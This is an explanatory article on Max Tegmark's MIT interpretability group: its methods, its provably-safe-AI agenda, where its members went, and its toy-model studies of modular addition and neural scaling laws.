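# Where researchers from Max Tegmark's MIT group went in frontier AI interpretability and alignment

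## What is Max Tegmark's research group at MIT, and what does it study?

Max Tegmark is a professor of physics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), where he leads a small research group that studies neural networks. The group works mainly on mechanistic interpretability, which means trying to work out what a trained network computes by examining its internals. Its members have mostly been young physicists and computer scientists. Several people who studied or published with Tegmark now work at Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

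Tegmark spent his first 25 years of research mainly on cosmology and quantum information, according to his MIT faculty page, *Max Tegmark*. He still works with HERA, a radio-astronomy collaboration, but his main interest is now the "physics of intelligence", which uses methods from physics to understand brains and AI systems. He also founded the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. The institute's page on him, also titled *Max Tegmark*, lists mechanistic interpretability and "guaranteed safe AI" as his current safety research. In a statement to the institute, he said he wants to understand how neural networks work internally because he will trust a superintelligence to be beneficial only if he can prove that it is.

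He is also a senior investigator at the Institute for Artificial Intelligence and Fundamental Interactions (IAIFI), which brings together physicists and AI researchers from MIT, Harvard, Northeastern and Tufts. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) set it up as one of its first national AI institutes and renewed its funding for five years in June 2026. Some of that money reaches the group. *Opening the AI black box* (Michaud, Liao and colleagues, 2024) acknowledges support from IAIFI, an NSF student fellowship and private donors such as Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype.

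### A sentence inside a transformer

*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) describes mechanistic interpretability as a search for the features, circuits (sets of connected parts that each do one job) and learned algorithms behind a network's behaviour. It adds in a note that researchers in the field still share no formal definition of a mechanistic description. Their working vocabulary is more settled.

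Take the words "Lisbon is a city in" and a language model that has to supply the next one. The model is a transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models. It cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words (suppose here that each word is one token), and swaps each token for a vector, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers. The five vectors then pass through dozens of layers. A layer reads the vectors, computes something from them and adds its result back in:

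new vector = old vector + what the layer computed

Each layer only adds to the vector at each position in the sentence, so every position has one running vector from the first layer to the last, called the **residual stream**. The vector's values at a given layer are an **activation**. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at "in" into a probability for every possible next token. "Portugal" should rank near the top, so information about Lisbon must have moved from the first position to the fifth.

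A **feature** is a property of the input that the network represents internally, often as a direction in the space of activations. If "is in Portugal" has a direction, the activations for "Lisbon" and "Porto" lie further along it than those for "Oslo" or "Kyoto". The activations for related concepts may lie on a straight line, a circle, a helix or some other shape, which is called the representation geometry.

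A researcher can look for the Portugal feature by training a **probe**. She runs the model on many sentences about cities, saves the activation x at each city's name, and labels it 1 if the city is in Portugal and 0 if it isn't. She then fits weights w and a constant b so that w·x + b is positive for the Portuguese cities and negative for the rest. If the probe also correctly sorts cities that weren't in its training data, the activations contain the information in a simple form, but this doesn't show that the model uses it. For example, the same activation may also contain the number of letters in the city's name, which doesn't help identify the country.

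A **causal intervention** tests this second point. The researcher removes the part of the activation above "Lisbon" that lies along the Portugal direction, adds an equal amount along a Norway direction, and runs the remaining layers. If "Norway" becomes a more likely next word than "Portugal", and a random change of the same size has no such effect, this is good evidence that the model uses the information the probe detected.

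A space of d dimensions has room for only d directions at right angles to one another, and a language model seems to track far more features than its few thousand dimensions, so the features can't all have separate directions, as described so far. In **superposition**, a model stores more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. The smallest case puts three features in a plane, with their directions 120 degrees apart. When only the first is active, with strength 1, the reading along the second direction is cos 120° = −0.5 instead of 0, and a unit that sets negative values to zero removes the error. When the first and second are both active at strength 1, each reads 0.5 instead of 1. Superposition therefore works well when few features are active at once, which is usually the case because most texts cover only a few topics.

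Superposition makes single coordinates of an activation hard to interpret, since each takes part in many features. A **sparse autoencoder** (SAE) is a second, separate network that tries to undo the overlap. It turns an activation x into a much longer list f of non-negative numbers, and rebuilds an approximation x′ from that list. In a common version, training makes the following quantity small:

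‖x − x′‖² + λ · (sum of the entries of f)

The first term rewards an accurate copy. The second, with a weight λ that the researcher picks, pushes most entries of f to zero. Researchers hope that each of the few units still active stands for one feature, so that "Lisbon" might switch on one unit for Portugal and another for capital cities. Unlike a probe, an SAE needs no labels and can find features that nobody thought to look for. But the formula doesn't measure meaning, so people have to check afterwards whether a unit matches a human concept.

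### From diagnosis to proof

In *Provably safe systems*, a self-described manifesto, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) set three goals for mechanistic interpretability: to diagnose trustworthiness, improve it and guarantee it. Most researchers in the field would accept the first two. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has written that looking inside models might let developers systematically block jailbreaks (prompts that bypass a model's safeguards) and might show what dangerous knowledge a model has. Tegmark differs from much of the field in seeking a guarantee. In a talk, *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark (2023) said that guardrails only try to prevent harm, and that "trying is not enough" against a superintelligent adversary.

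In the manifesto, Tegmark and Omohundro argue that people could accept code from an AI they don't trust, provided that it comes with a proof that the code meets their safety requirements. Some of these requirements can be written in a formal language, for instance that nobody gets into a computer without valid credentials. An AI system, however clever, cannot prove a false theorem. Finding a proof means searching an exponentially large space of strings, but checking one is fast, and a verifier for the MetaMath proof system takes 300 lines of Python. They find the inside of a language model "far too messy" to verify easily, so they infer that the powerful systems we eventually run should mostly not be neural networks. They think we would lose little by this, because the strength of a network lies in learning, where gradients guide the search for good parameters. Once training has found a good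 algorithm, they argue, ordinary software could run it as efficiently.

Under this plan, researchers would use interpretability to extract the algorithm from the network, rewrite it as code, prove the code correct, and then stop using the network.

Most of the risk lies in two of these steps. The first is the assumption that what a large network knows will fit into code of manageable size. Tegmark and Omohundro themselves point out that machine-learned translators beat anything humans know how to program, and they don't show that a compact translation program exists. The second is the assumption that a proof about a formal description of a machine will hold for the machine itself, which may differ from the description. Tegmark and Omohundro appeal to Gödel's completeness theorem, by which any statement true in all models has a proof. They argue that because computers have finitely many states,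 a safety property without a proof must have some violation, which a capable adversary may find. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who had a similar worry that a proof based on current physics might become irrelevant when physicists next revise their theories. Tegmark and Omohundro accept part of this, since they list bounding the errors of any formal model of hardware as an open problem.

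For small networks the group has carried the plan out. Michaud and colleagues built a system, MIPS, that trains a network on a task and converts the result into a Python program. It works on recurrent networks, which read a list one item at a time and carry a hidden state h forward:

hᵢ = f(hᵢ₋₁, xᵢ),  yᵢ = g(hᵢ)

where x is the input, y the output, and f and g are small networks themselves. MIPS first searches for the smallest network that does the task with perfect accuracy. It then tidies the weights. Many different settings of the weights produce identical behaviour, so the program is free to pick the simplest, a move that the authors compare to gauge fixing in physics. Next it looks at where the hidden states lie. In a network that adds two binary numbers, ten thousand hidden states fell into four tight clusters, which encode two bits, the output digit and the carry. In tasks with integers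 the states tend to form a lattice. Given the points 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7, MIPS notices that every gap is a multiple of 1.5 and rewrites them as 1.5 × {1, 2, 4, 5} + 0.2, which recovers the integers underneath. Last, it searches for the shortest formulas that reproduce the table of states and outputs, and prints them as code. For binary addition it rediscovered the ripple-carry adder, the method of carrying digits that children learn at school.

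MIPS solved 32 of 62 tasks. GPT-4 Turbo, then OpenAI's newest model, solved 30 from examples alone, and MIPS solved 13 that GPT-4 Turbo did not. That comparison dates from January 2024, so it is weak evidence about current language models. The method's limits are still relevant. Michaud and colleagues had dropped any task that their networks could not learn perfectly, no network needed more than 81 hidden dimensions, and MIPS failed where a network computed with continuous quantities rather than discrete states. They formally verified one extracted program, the adder. Working by hand in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker, they proved that it is correct for all binary numbers and not only for those in the test set.

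Since then Tegmark has put more weight on a different route to the same end, one that doesn't require anyone to read a network. In *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025), a collaboration between MIT and the Beneficial AI Foundation with Tegmark as last author, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues gave language models a formal specification and had them write both a program and a proof that it met the specification. A checker returned any errors, and the model usually had five attempts. Over a benchmark of 12,504 specifications, success rates were 82% in Dafny, 44% in Verus (a verifier for the language Rust) and 27% in Lean, a language popular with mathematicians. The gap overstates the difference between the languages, because the Lean set contains thousands of tasks that the others lack. They also found a handful of specifications that a trivial program could satisfy, so a valid proof doesn't guarantee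 that a program does what was intended.

The 2023 manifesto expressed some unease about this route, because an AI that can write down everything it knows as code might already have to be as capable as a human, and by then it could be too late. In a later talk, *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark (2025) saw the same link between capability and export as a reason for hope, conjecturing that the share of its knowledge a network can export grows with its intelligence. He offered no measurement of this, and a good one seems hard to get before such systems exist.

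Work on the original approach continues. *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis* (2026) reports that short programs can approximate and replace a substantial fraction of attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between positions, without much change in the language model's behavior. Methods that give proofs about a network still run only on small models, according to *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026), because proof and verification are hard to scale to modern transformers. Researchers cannot yet give that guarantee for the large models that companies deploy, and in practice they use interpretability to diagnose and improve those models.

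### Habits from physics

MIPS is also representative of how the group likes to work. Michaud and colleagues took the smallest network that would do the job and looked for a simple geometric form inside it. They also compared the network's size with a simple calculation of the storage the task needs. When the task was to repeat the item k places back in a list, the smallest successful network had k + 1 hidden dimensions, exactly enough to store the current item and the k before it. They present this as a result they explained afterward, so it isn't quite a prediction. The same reasoning applies to a task they treat separately. A program that sums the last five numbers should need five stored values, and the code that MIPS extracted has five variables.

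A stricter version of this approach derives the number first and then measures it. *Neural Thermodynamic Laws for Large Language Model Training* (Liu, 2025) uses ideas from thermodynamics to derive how the learning rate, the size of each adjustment to the weights, should change during training. Engineers otherwise set it largely by trial and error. The theory's success will depend on whether its predictions hold for larger models and other training algorithms, which the paper leaves to future work.

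Ziming Liu, a former student of Tegmark's, has written more than anyone else in the group about what physicists bring to AI. His slides *Physics of AI* describe a mindset of starting from experiments, keeping only the degrees of freedom that matter, watching how a system changes over time, and valuing mental pictures above rigour. The usual tool is the toy model, a small network on a task simple enough for researchers to analyse its whole behaviour. In *When I say "toy models", what do I mean?*, Liu admits that colleagues find the idea confusing and suspect that such models are useless. One answer is to build several models that trade realism against simplicity. Liu, Liu and colleagues did this in *Physics of Skill Learning*, proposing three models to explain why networks often pick up one skill just as they finish another. In *Physics of AI Requires Mindset Shifts*, Liu (2025) also wants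 researchers to play with toy models without a result in mind, though he doesn't promise that the insights will make any system perform better.

Some interpretability researchers work differently. The essay *Interpretability through two lenses* compares research with SAEs to biology, because it produces millions of features that somebody then has to interpret, much as naturalists catalogue insects. Researchers outside MIT also borrow methods from physics. In his talk *Physics of AI*, which shares its title with Liu's slides, Sébastien Bubeck of Microsoft Research recommended controlled experiments followed by toy mathematical models and "non-fully-rigorous" reasoning. His examples, which resemble projects from Tegmark's group, were transformers that learn to solve simple linear equations and a two-layer network trained on a simple coding problem.

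## Who came out of the group, and where did they go?

Few people learned these habits from Tegmark directly. The Tegmark AI Safety Group's home page, in a version from when Subhash Kantamneni was still at MIT, lists him as a master's student alongside four PhD students (Ziming Liu, Eric Michaud, David Baek and Josh Engels) and no postdocs. Engels now works at Google DeepMind and Kantamneni at Anthropic. Wes Gurnee and Samuel Marks, who also work at Anthropic, published with Tegmark, but each had his main supervisor elsewhere.

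Here, a group member is someone Tegmark supervised as a student or postdoc. A collaborator is someone who published with the group but whose main supervisor or job was elsewhere. The last column of the table gives the date of the latest public record of each person's position.

| Name | Tie to the group | Years | Next post | Latest confirmed post | Date of confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
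| Subhash Kantamneni | Member, master's student | Degree in May 2025 | Place on Berkeley's PhD programme (unclear whether he took it up) | Anthropic | Undated |
| Josh Engels | Member, PhD student | Master's degree in May 2025 | Google DeepMind | Research scientist, Google DeepMind | August 2026 |
| Eric Michaud | Member, PhD student | 2021–2025 | Residency at Goodfire, summer 2025 | None named since his PhD | January 2026 |
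| Ziming Liu | Member, PhD student | 2021–2025 | Postdoc at Stanford | Assistant professor, Tsinghua University | May 2026 |
| David Baek | Member, PhD student | Since September 2023 | None yet | PhD student, MIT | April 2025 |
| Isaac Liao | Member, master's student | Degree in May 2024 | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | – |
| Vedang Lad | Member, master's student | Degree in May 2024 | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | – |
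| Wes Gurnee | Collaborator, MIT PhD under Dimitris Bertsimas | PhD in February 2025 | Anthropic | Anthropic | June 2026 |
| Samuel Marks | Collaborator, Harvard PhD under Mark Kisin | PhD in May 2023 | Postdoc at Northeastern University | Team lead, Anthropic | June 2026 |
| Ouail Kitouni | Collaborator, co-author in 2022 | PhD student in 2022 | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | – |
| Niklas Nolte | Collaborator, co-author in 2022 | Co-author in 2022 | Meta AI | Meta AI | Undated |

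The dates matter because people in this field change jobs quickly, and because directories compiled automatically from the web contain errors. For example, one lists Tegmark under Anthropic.

### The students

In April 2025, Subhash Kantamneni was a master's student in electrical engineering and computer science, advised by Tegmark, according to his contributor page for the Singapore Conference on AI (SCAI, *Subhash Kantamneni*, 2025). The University of California, Berkeley, had recently accepted him as a PhD student. He finished his master's thesis, *Towards AI Safety via Interpretability and Oversight* (Kantamneni, 2025), a month later. Two of its three parts are interpretability work on how language models add numbers and whether SAEs make better probes. The third is about scalable oversight, the idea that weaker AI systems could supervise stronger ones. The group's later papers also moved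 from physics towards alignment. One of them is "Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight" (2025), which Engels, Baek and Kantamneni wrote with Tegmark (ML Anthology, *Tegmark, Max*).

Kantamneni's move to Anthropic is the least well documented in the table. It is unclear when he joined or whether he spent time at Berkeley first.

Engels most likely left for a job at Google DeepMind before finishing his doctorate. The group's page lists him as a PhD student, but MIT's full catalogue record for his May 2025 thesis, *Towards More Interpretable AI With Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, 2025), gives the degree as a Master of Science, with Tegmark as adviser. Doctoral students in computer science often collect a master's degree on the way, so this doesn't rule out a later doctorate. But none is mentioned in *Joshua Engels (Josh)*, an August 2026 profile from MATS, a fellowship programme that pairs newcomers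 to AI safety research with mentors. The profile describes him as a research scientist on Google DeepMind's AGI Safety and Alignment team who was "previously" a PhD student with Tegmark.

Engels now mentors MATS fellows himself. He offers them one or two hours of individual meetings a week, according to MATS's *Joshua Engels*, and prefers fellows who have already led the direction of at least one research project. At least one person from MIT, Riya Tyagi, has since worked with him through MATS. She wrote a 2025 paper with Baek, Liu and Tegmark on a new loss function for training interpretable networks, and later became a MATS fellow under Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind. Engels co-authored the work she did as a fellow. She isn't included in the count because a fellowship isn't a job at the company.

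Liu and Michaud are the two members with completed doctorates, both in physics. Liu had been in the group since February 2021, according to his student résumé, and submitted his thesis, *Enlightening Artificial Intelligence with Science* (Liu, 2025), in September 2025. Its first part uses science to design AI models, such as Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks, whose structure comes from a mathematical theorem. The second part uses scientific methods to explain how existing models behave, and the third uses AI to rediscover structures in physics such as conservation laws.

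He has kept to this plan since. He discussed the same three areas in AIVO's *AI + Science*, an interview after his PhD. Tsinghua University's staff profile, *Ziming Liu*, lists them as his research directions and includes mechanistic interpretability among his future interests. The profile omits the postdoctoral position he held at Stanford before joining Tsinghua. Liu has the clearest academic career of anyone in the table, and he can now supervise his own students.

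Michaud arrived in 2021 with a mathematics degree from Berkeley. According to his CV, he had already done some safety research in the summer of 2020 as an intern at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, where he tested ways to interpret learned reward functions, the formulas that a system infers for what people want. His PhD thesis is titled *Decomposing Deep Neural Network Minds into Parts*. In the summer of 2025 he was a resident at Goodfire, an interpretability start-up, where he studied how SAEs improve with size when a feature traces out a curve or surface instead of a single direction. That November he gave talks at Stanford's Enigma Project and at Simplex, an AI safety organisation. According to his home page as of January 2026, which listed no employer, he had just completed the PhD. Start-ups sometimes use residencies to try out future employees, but nothing public shows that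 his became a permanent job.

Baek began his PhD in September 2023, in the same department as Engels and Kantamneni. He had previously worked on superconducting quantum circuits, and he now lists his interests as representation learning, the interpretability of language models, and alignment. His April 2025 CV lists him as a student under Tegmark, and his home page showed no move to a company that October.

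### The collaborators

Gurnee is the hardest person to classify. MIT's catalogue lists Dimitris Bertsimas as the only adviser for his doctoral thesis, *Towards an Artificial Neuroscience* (Gurnee, 2025). Bertsimas works on operations research, the mathematics of making good decisions under constraints. By that record, Gurnee is a collaborator of Tegmark's. But according to MATS's *Wes Gurnee*, he did his later PhD research on interpretability with Bertsimas, Tegmark and other MATS fellows, which sounds closer to joint supervision. The thesis draws on both men. One chapter uses methods for choosing the few most useful variables out of many, a speciality of Bertsimas's, to find small sets of neurons that encode a concept. Another, on how language models represent space and time, grew out of a paper with Tegmark.

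Gurnee was also a MATS fellow under Nanda in the winter of 2022–23, before the work with Tegmark that MATS describes. After his PhD he joined Anthropic's interpretability team, and in June 2026 MATS listed him there under "Model Psych and Biology".

Marks has a looser tie to Tegmark's group. On an old Harvard web page, he describes his PhD, which he received in May 2023, as a study of p-adic Hodge theory and prismatic cohomology, both topics in pure mathematics. He then moved to interpretability as a postdoc with David Bau at Northeastern University. MATS's *Sam Marks* lists him in the programme's summer 2022 cohort, so he too had come across AI safety research before he worked with Tegmark's group. He wrote a 2023 paper with Tegmark on how language models represent true and false statements, and later one on circuits with Michaud and Bau. Michaud had given a talk to Bau's group in April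 2023. Marks now leads Anthropic's Cognitive Oversight team.

MATS, rather than Tegmark's group, may therefore explain how both men got into this work. It was also much larger than the group, with 31 fellows and 7 mentors in Marks's cohort and 58 fellows and 17 mentors in Gurnee's.

Ouail Kitouni and Niklas Nolte wrote *Towards Understanding Grokking* (2022) with Liu, Michaud, Tegmark and the MIT physicist Mike Williams. Grokking is when a network memorises its training examples and then, long afterwards, starts to get new examples right as well. Kitouni was a PhD student at the time of the paper, and his present post is unconfirmed. Nolte is at Meta AI, according to the alumni list of IAIFI, the physics and AI institute to which Tegmark belongs. The page for Tegmark's group lists neither of them as a member.

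### Earlier students

The share of the group's former members who are at Anthropic and Google DeepMind depends on when you count the group as having begun. Tegmark came to MIT in September 2004 as a cosmologist, and the university's thesis archive lists students of his who had no connection with machine learning. Hrant Gharibyan, for example, wrote an undergraduate thesis, *The life of quanta*, on entanglement, wormholes and the second law of thermodynamics. It would make little sense to include him in the calculation.

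Other cases are less clear. Peurifoy (2018), in another undergraduate thesis, *The physics of artificial intelligence*, worked on neural networks whose weights form unitary matrices. Multiplying a vector by such a matrix leaves its length unchanged, so a signal can pass through many layers without fading or blowing up. In the thesis's experiments, this let networks retain information over many more layers. The thesis resembles the group's later work in applying physics to AI and using one or two toy tasks, but it isn't interpretability research, and it predates Anthropic's founding in 2021.

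That same year is a reasonable starting point for the group in its present form, because Liu and Michaud both joined then. The thesis archive adds two members from the following years whom the group's page omits, Isaac Liao and Vedang Lad. Both completed a Master of Engineering under Tegmark in May 2024, and both worked on MIPS, which turns small networks into Python programs. Liao's thesis, *Automated Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2024), also covers work with Engels on circular representations in language models. In the other half of his thesis, *Mechanistic Interpretability for Progress Towards Quantitative AI Safety* (2024), Lad removed and swapped layers of language models and found that the models stayed surprisingly accurate. The archive doesn't record what graduates did next, and where the two of them went remains unconfirmed.

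The same is true of some people from the group's earlier work on discovering formulas in data. Silviu-Marian Udrescu, who wrote the program AI Feynman with Tegmark, is on IAIFI's alumni list with no position given. Andrew Tan, who co-wrote the program's second version, is listed only under MIT.

No former postdoc of Tegmark's is known to have joined an interpretability or alignment team at Anthropic or Google DeepMind. The people confirmed to have done so are all former students or collaborators.

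### How many went to the frontier companies?

Of the people Tegmark supervised, one is at Anthropic and one is at Google DeepMind. Including collaborators raises Anthropic's total to three and leaves Google DeepMind's at one. The claim that Anthropic hired three people from Tegmark's group is therefore true only in a loose sense, since two of the three did their doctorates under someone else. If Gurnee's work with Tegmark counts as supervision, Anthropic has two members of the group and one collaborator.

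The proportion who went to one of these companies also depends on who is counted. It is two of the five students on the group's page, two of seven if Liao and Lad are included, and four of eleven across the whole table, or five of eleven if Meta AI is grouped with the other two companies.

I would put little weight on the last of these figures.

The four collaborators are included because people tend to remember co-authors who join famous companies and forget those who don't. Michaud's publication list gives a fairer sample. Excluding one very large survey, it has eleven papers he wrote with Tegmark, with 22 other co-authors in total. Of those 22, only Engels and Gurnee have a confirmed post at Anthropic or Google DeepMind. The true number could be higher, because most of the others have no confirmed destination. A few, such as Williams, were established scientists with no reason to move.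 The sample also misses Kantamneni, who co-wrote none of these papers, and Marks, whose paper with Michaud did not involve Tegmark.

The survey *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) has 29 authors, including Michaud and Tegmark, along with Nanda of Google DeepMind and Joshua Batson and Jack Lindsey of Anthropic. If sharing one paper were enough to count someone as a product of the group, Tegmark would get credit for researchers who were already doing this work at those companies.

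IAIFI's alumni list allows a rough comparison with other young researchers who combined physics and AI in the same city. Of the roughly eighty former fellows and junior investigators on it, one is listed at Anthropic (Anna Golubeva) and one at Google DeepMind (Rumen Dangovski), neither with a listed connection to Tegmark's group. Most of the others with a listed destination are at universities, and some went into finance or to other technology companies. The rate for Tegmark's group, two out of five, is far higher, but the comparison is weak. More than a dozen entries are blank, and Liu and Michaud are missing. Many of the people listed worked on particle physics or astronomy and may never have wanted a job in AI safety, whereas students who chose a group with "AI Safety" in its name probably did.

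Surprisingly, none of the four people at Anthropic and Google DeepMind took a graduate degree in physics. Engels and Kantamneni were in MIT's Department of Electrical Engineering and Computer Science, Gurnee was in operations research, and Marks was in pure mathematics. The two members who did take graduate degrees in physics are Liu, who became a professor, and Michaud, whose next job is unknown. With so few people, Michaud's next job could change this pattern.

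## How did the group use toy models?

A toy model can show that a network is able to solve a task in an unexpected way, and researchers can check their explanation against every possible input. They still need a separate test to find out whether a large language model does the same. The group's two best-known toy models are both from 2023. One concerns networks that add numbers, and its conclusions are about those networks. The other uses an invented task to explain why language models improve so smoothly as they grow, so it depends more on such a test.

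### Two ways to add on a circle

The adding networks come from research on grokking, in which a network generalises long after memorising its training data. Researchers often study grokking with modular addition, where totals wrap around at a fixed number, as hours do on a clock.

Neel Nanda and colleagues had found a small transformer that does modular addition by adding angles, a method that became known as the Clock algorithm. Modulo 12, for example, each unit is worth 30°, so 8 is at 240° and 7 is at 210°. Their sum is 450°, a full turn plus 90°, and 90° is the position of 3.

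The network learns a vector for each number, and these vectors form a circle, so that the number a has the coordinates (cos wa, sin wa) for some fixed angle w. To add two angles it relies on a formula from school trigonometry:

cos(wa + wb) = cos wa · cos wb − sin wa · sin wb

This means multiplying something that depends on a by something that depends on b. Attention can do that because it multiplies the information it moves between positions by weights that also depend on the input.

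Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, looked at what happens without this help. They trained two one-layer transformers to add modulo 59, one with normal attention and one with attention fixed so that both inputs always got the same weight. Both networks learned the task and arranged the numbers in circles, but the one with fixed attention did not behave like a Clock. In a Clock, the output generally responds differently to a small change in the first number's vector than to a small change in the second's. The two responses were 99% similar in the network with fixed attention and 33% similar in the normal one. The network with fixed attention also gave the right answer a higher score when the two inputs were close together on the circle, which would not be expected of a Clock.

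This network averaged the two vectors. Take 8 and 7 modulo 12 again. The average of the points at 240° and 210° lies inside the circle, in the direction of 225°. The numbers 1 and 2 also add up to 3, and the average of their points, at 30° and 60°, lies in the direction of 45°, exactly opposite. Every pair that adds up to 3 has its average on the line through these two points, so the network only has to work out which line it is on. Doubling the angle does this, since 2 × 225° and 2 × 45° both come to 90° once full turns are removed. A network can double an angle with little more than absolute values, because

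|cos t| − |sin t| ≈ cos 2t

and units that set negative values to zero can easily compute an absolute value. The region around each line looks like a pair of opposite slices, hence the name Pizza algorithm.

The Pizza algorithm works poorly for pairs of numbers on opposite sides of the circle. Modulo 12, 1 and 7 add up to 8, while 2 and 8 add up to 10, but the average of each pair is the centre of the circle. No two numbers are exactly opposite modulo 59, but nearly opposite pairs cause similar errors. Using several circles, each with the numbers in a different order, reduced these errors. When Zhong and colleagues left the network only one circle, its accuracy fell to 32.8%, and with three circles it was 91.4%.

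They also compared both formulas with the outputs of the fixed-attention network, one circle at a time. The Pizza formula explained 99% of the variation and the Clock formula 75%. A researcher who knew only about the Clock might have taken 75% as decent support for it.

To find out what determines which algorithm a network learns, they mixed normal and fixed attention in varying proportions and trained networks of different widths. Networks with more normal attention learned the Clock algorithm, and those with less learned the Pizza algorithm. Wider networks needed more normal attention to learn the Clock. Their explanation is that extra width makes the ordinary layers more capable but helps attention less, because attention still multiplies each vector by a single number.

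Clock and Pizza describe only a minority of the networks that Zhong and colleagues trained. By a strict definition of a circle, 34% of the one-layer transformers that solved the task had circular vectors, and the share was between 6% and 12% for networks with two to four layers. Some of the others arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, which Zhong and colleagues left for later study.

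Other researchers have since questioned whether Clock and Pizza are separate algorithms. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues argued that both are versions of an approximate Chinese remainder theorem. The exact theorem identifies a number from its remainders. For example, the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13 is 10. In the network, each circle narrows the answer down to a group of candidates, and the right answer is the one that all the groups share. McCracken and colleagues still accepted that Clock and Pizza circuits could compute this in very different ways.

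By December 2025, largely the same researchers had dropped that concession. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) downloaded one Clock and one Pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had published. They grouped the neurons by the circle they belonged to and plotted the inputs to each group. Both networks produced the same filled disc, the shape that averaging would give. They then trained hundreds of new networks and found that, on this measure, those with normal attention were almost indistinguishable from those with fixed attention. They concluded that the Clock is possible in theory but doesn't arise naturally.

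How far this undermines the 2023 paper depends on what counts as the same algorithm. Zhong and colleagues compared outputs and gradients, while Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues compared the shapes of representations, and networks that match on one measure can differ on the other. Researchers can check all 3,481 possible inputs to the task (59 × 59), but they still disagree about what the networks do. Language models are harder to study, though the group later found that these models represent numbers as a helix, a related shape.

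### Scaling laws from discrete skills

A language model's loss measures how badly it predicts the next token. When developers enlarge a model or train it on more text, its average loss falls smoothly, following a curve close to a power law, called a scaling law. But particular abilities sometimes appear abruptly. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposed that the smooth curve is an average over many small jumps.

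They imagine that what a model can learn comes in indivisible pieces, or **quanta**. A quantum might be a single fact, or the skill of continuing a numbered list, and a network has either learned it or not. The name refers to Max Planck's idea that energy comes in discrete amounts. The theory assumes that networks learn the most frequently used quanta first, and that the frequencies follow a power law. If p_k is the share of predictions that depend on the k-th most used quantum, then

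p_k ∝ k^−(α+1)

where α is a positive number. In the simplest version each prediction depends on one quantum only. Its loss is b before the network learns that quantum and a lower value, a, afterwards. A network that has learned the first n quanta then has an average loss of

L = a + (b − a) · (p_{n+1} + p_{n+2} + …)

The first term, a, remains however many quanta the network learns. The rest is the reducible loss, which is proportional to the combined frequency of everything the network hasn't learned yet. For large n an integral approximates the sum:

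∫ k^−(α+1) dk, from n to infinity, = n^−α / α

So the reducible loss is proportional to n^−α. If each quantum takes up the same number of parameters, n is proportional to the network's size, so the reducible loss is proportional to that size raised to the power −α.

The exponent for data scaling is different. Suppose a network needs τ examples of a quantum to learn it. A training set of D examples contains about D · p_k uses of the k-th quantum, so the network learns quanta up to the n-th, where D · p_n = τ. This makes n proportional to D^(1/(α+1)), and the reducible loss proportional to D^(−α/(α+1)).

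If α = 0.5, learning four times as many quanta halves the reducible loss, because 4^−0.5 = 1/2. This takes four times the parameters but eight times the data. The quantum at rank 4n comes up only 1/4^1.5 = 1/8 as often as the one at rank n, so the training set must be eight times larger to contain enough examples of it. The formula for data gives the same result, since the exponent α/(α+1) is 1/3 and 8^(−1/3) is also 1/2.

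Michaud and colleagues first tested the theory on a task they had designed to fit it, made up of 500 subtasks whose frequencies follow a power law with α = 0.4. Each input contains a marker for one subtask, followed by 100 random bits, and the network has to determine whether the number of ones among three bits specific to that subtask is odd or even. The network made no visible progress on each subtask for a while, then learned it quickly. It learned the subtasks roughly in order of frequency, and the average loss fell smoothly.

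The exponents fitted less well. The theory predicts an exponent of about 0.29 for training steps, using the same formula as for data, but the measured value was about 0.45 because networks learned the rarer subtasks sooner than the theory assumes. The theory also treats the subtasks as separate, although they share one network. *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws* (2024) suggests this may work because parameters that help with frequent skills change much faster than those that help with rare ones, so the network learns the skills in stages, with little interaction between them.

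The toy task shows that discrete skills can produce a scaling law, but not that ordinary text has the required structure, because the researchers built the power law into the task. To study ordinary text, they measured the loss of seven models from Pythia, a set of openly available language models of different sizes, on about 10 million tokens. Across the six smallest models, the loss fell as a power of the number of parameters, with an exponent of 0.083. The largest model broke the trend, and they left it out of the fit. At that rate, halving the loss would take a model about 4,000 times as large.

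On some tokens the loss dropped suddenly at a particular model size, as the theory predicts, but on most it fell gradually. Michaud and colleagues suggest that the tokens with gradual improvement depend on several quanta, just as some inherited traits depend on many genes. This explanation makes the theory harder to disprove, because it can then fit a sudden drop, a gradual one or anything in between. They acknowledge that a smooth process might be the simpler explanation, and that their riskiest assumption was probably that everything a model learns is discrete.

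They also looked for the quanta themselves. They took 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted well and computed each token's gradient, which describes how changing each parameter would alter the loss. Then they grouped tokens with similar gradients, reasoning that the model probably uses the same internal parts to predict them. Many of the 400 groups made sense, such as one consisting of numbers that continued a sequence.

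If the groups are quanta, the scaling curve implies that their sizes should fall with rank at an exponent of about −1.08. The measured exponent was −1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2. The two values agree within that uncertainty, but any prediction from −1.04 to −1.44 would have agreed too. When the researchers applied the method to their toy task, which had a known exponent of −1.4, it gave about −1.1. The test could therefore have ruled out a very wrong exponent, but it gives little support to −1.08 specifically.

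### Other explanations of the same curve

Some of the first corrections to the quantization model came from the people who proposed it. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025), by Liu, Michaud, Tegmark and others, reported that the model predicts the exponent for parameters well but usually underestimates the one for training steps. The paper compared it with a "domino" model, in which learning one skill sets off the next. The domino model gives the same exponent for parameters and steps, which seems closer to published results, though the paper doesn't claim that it fully describes scaling.

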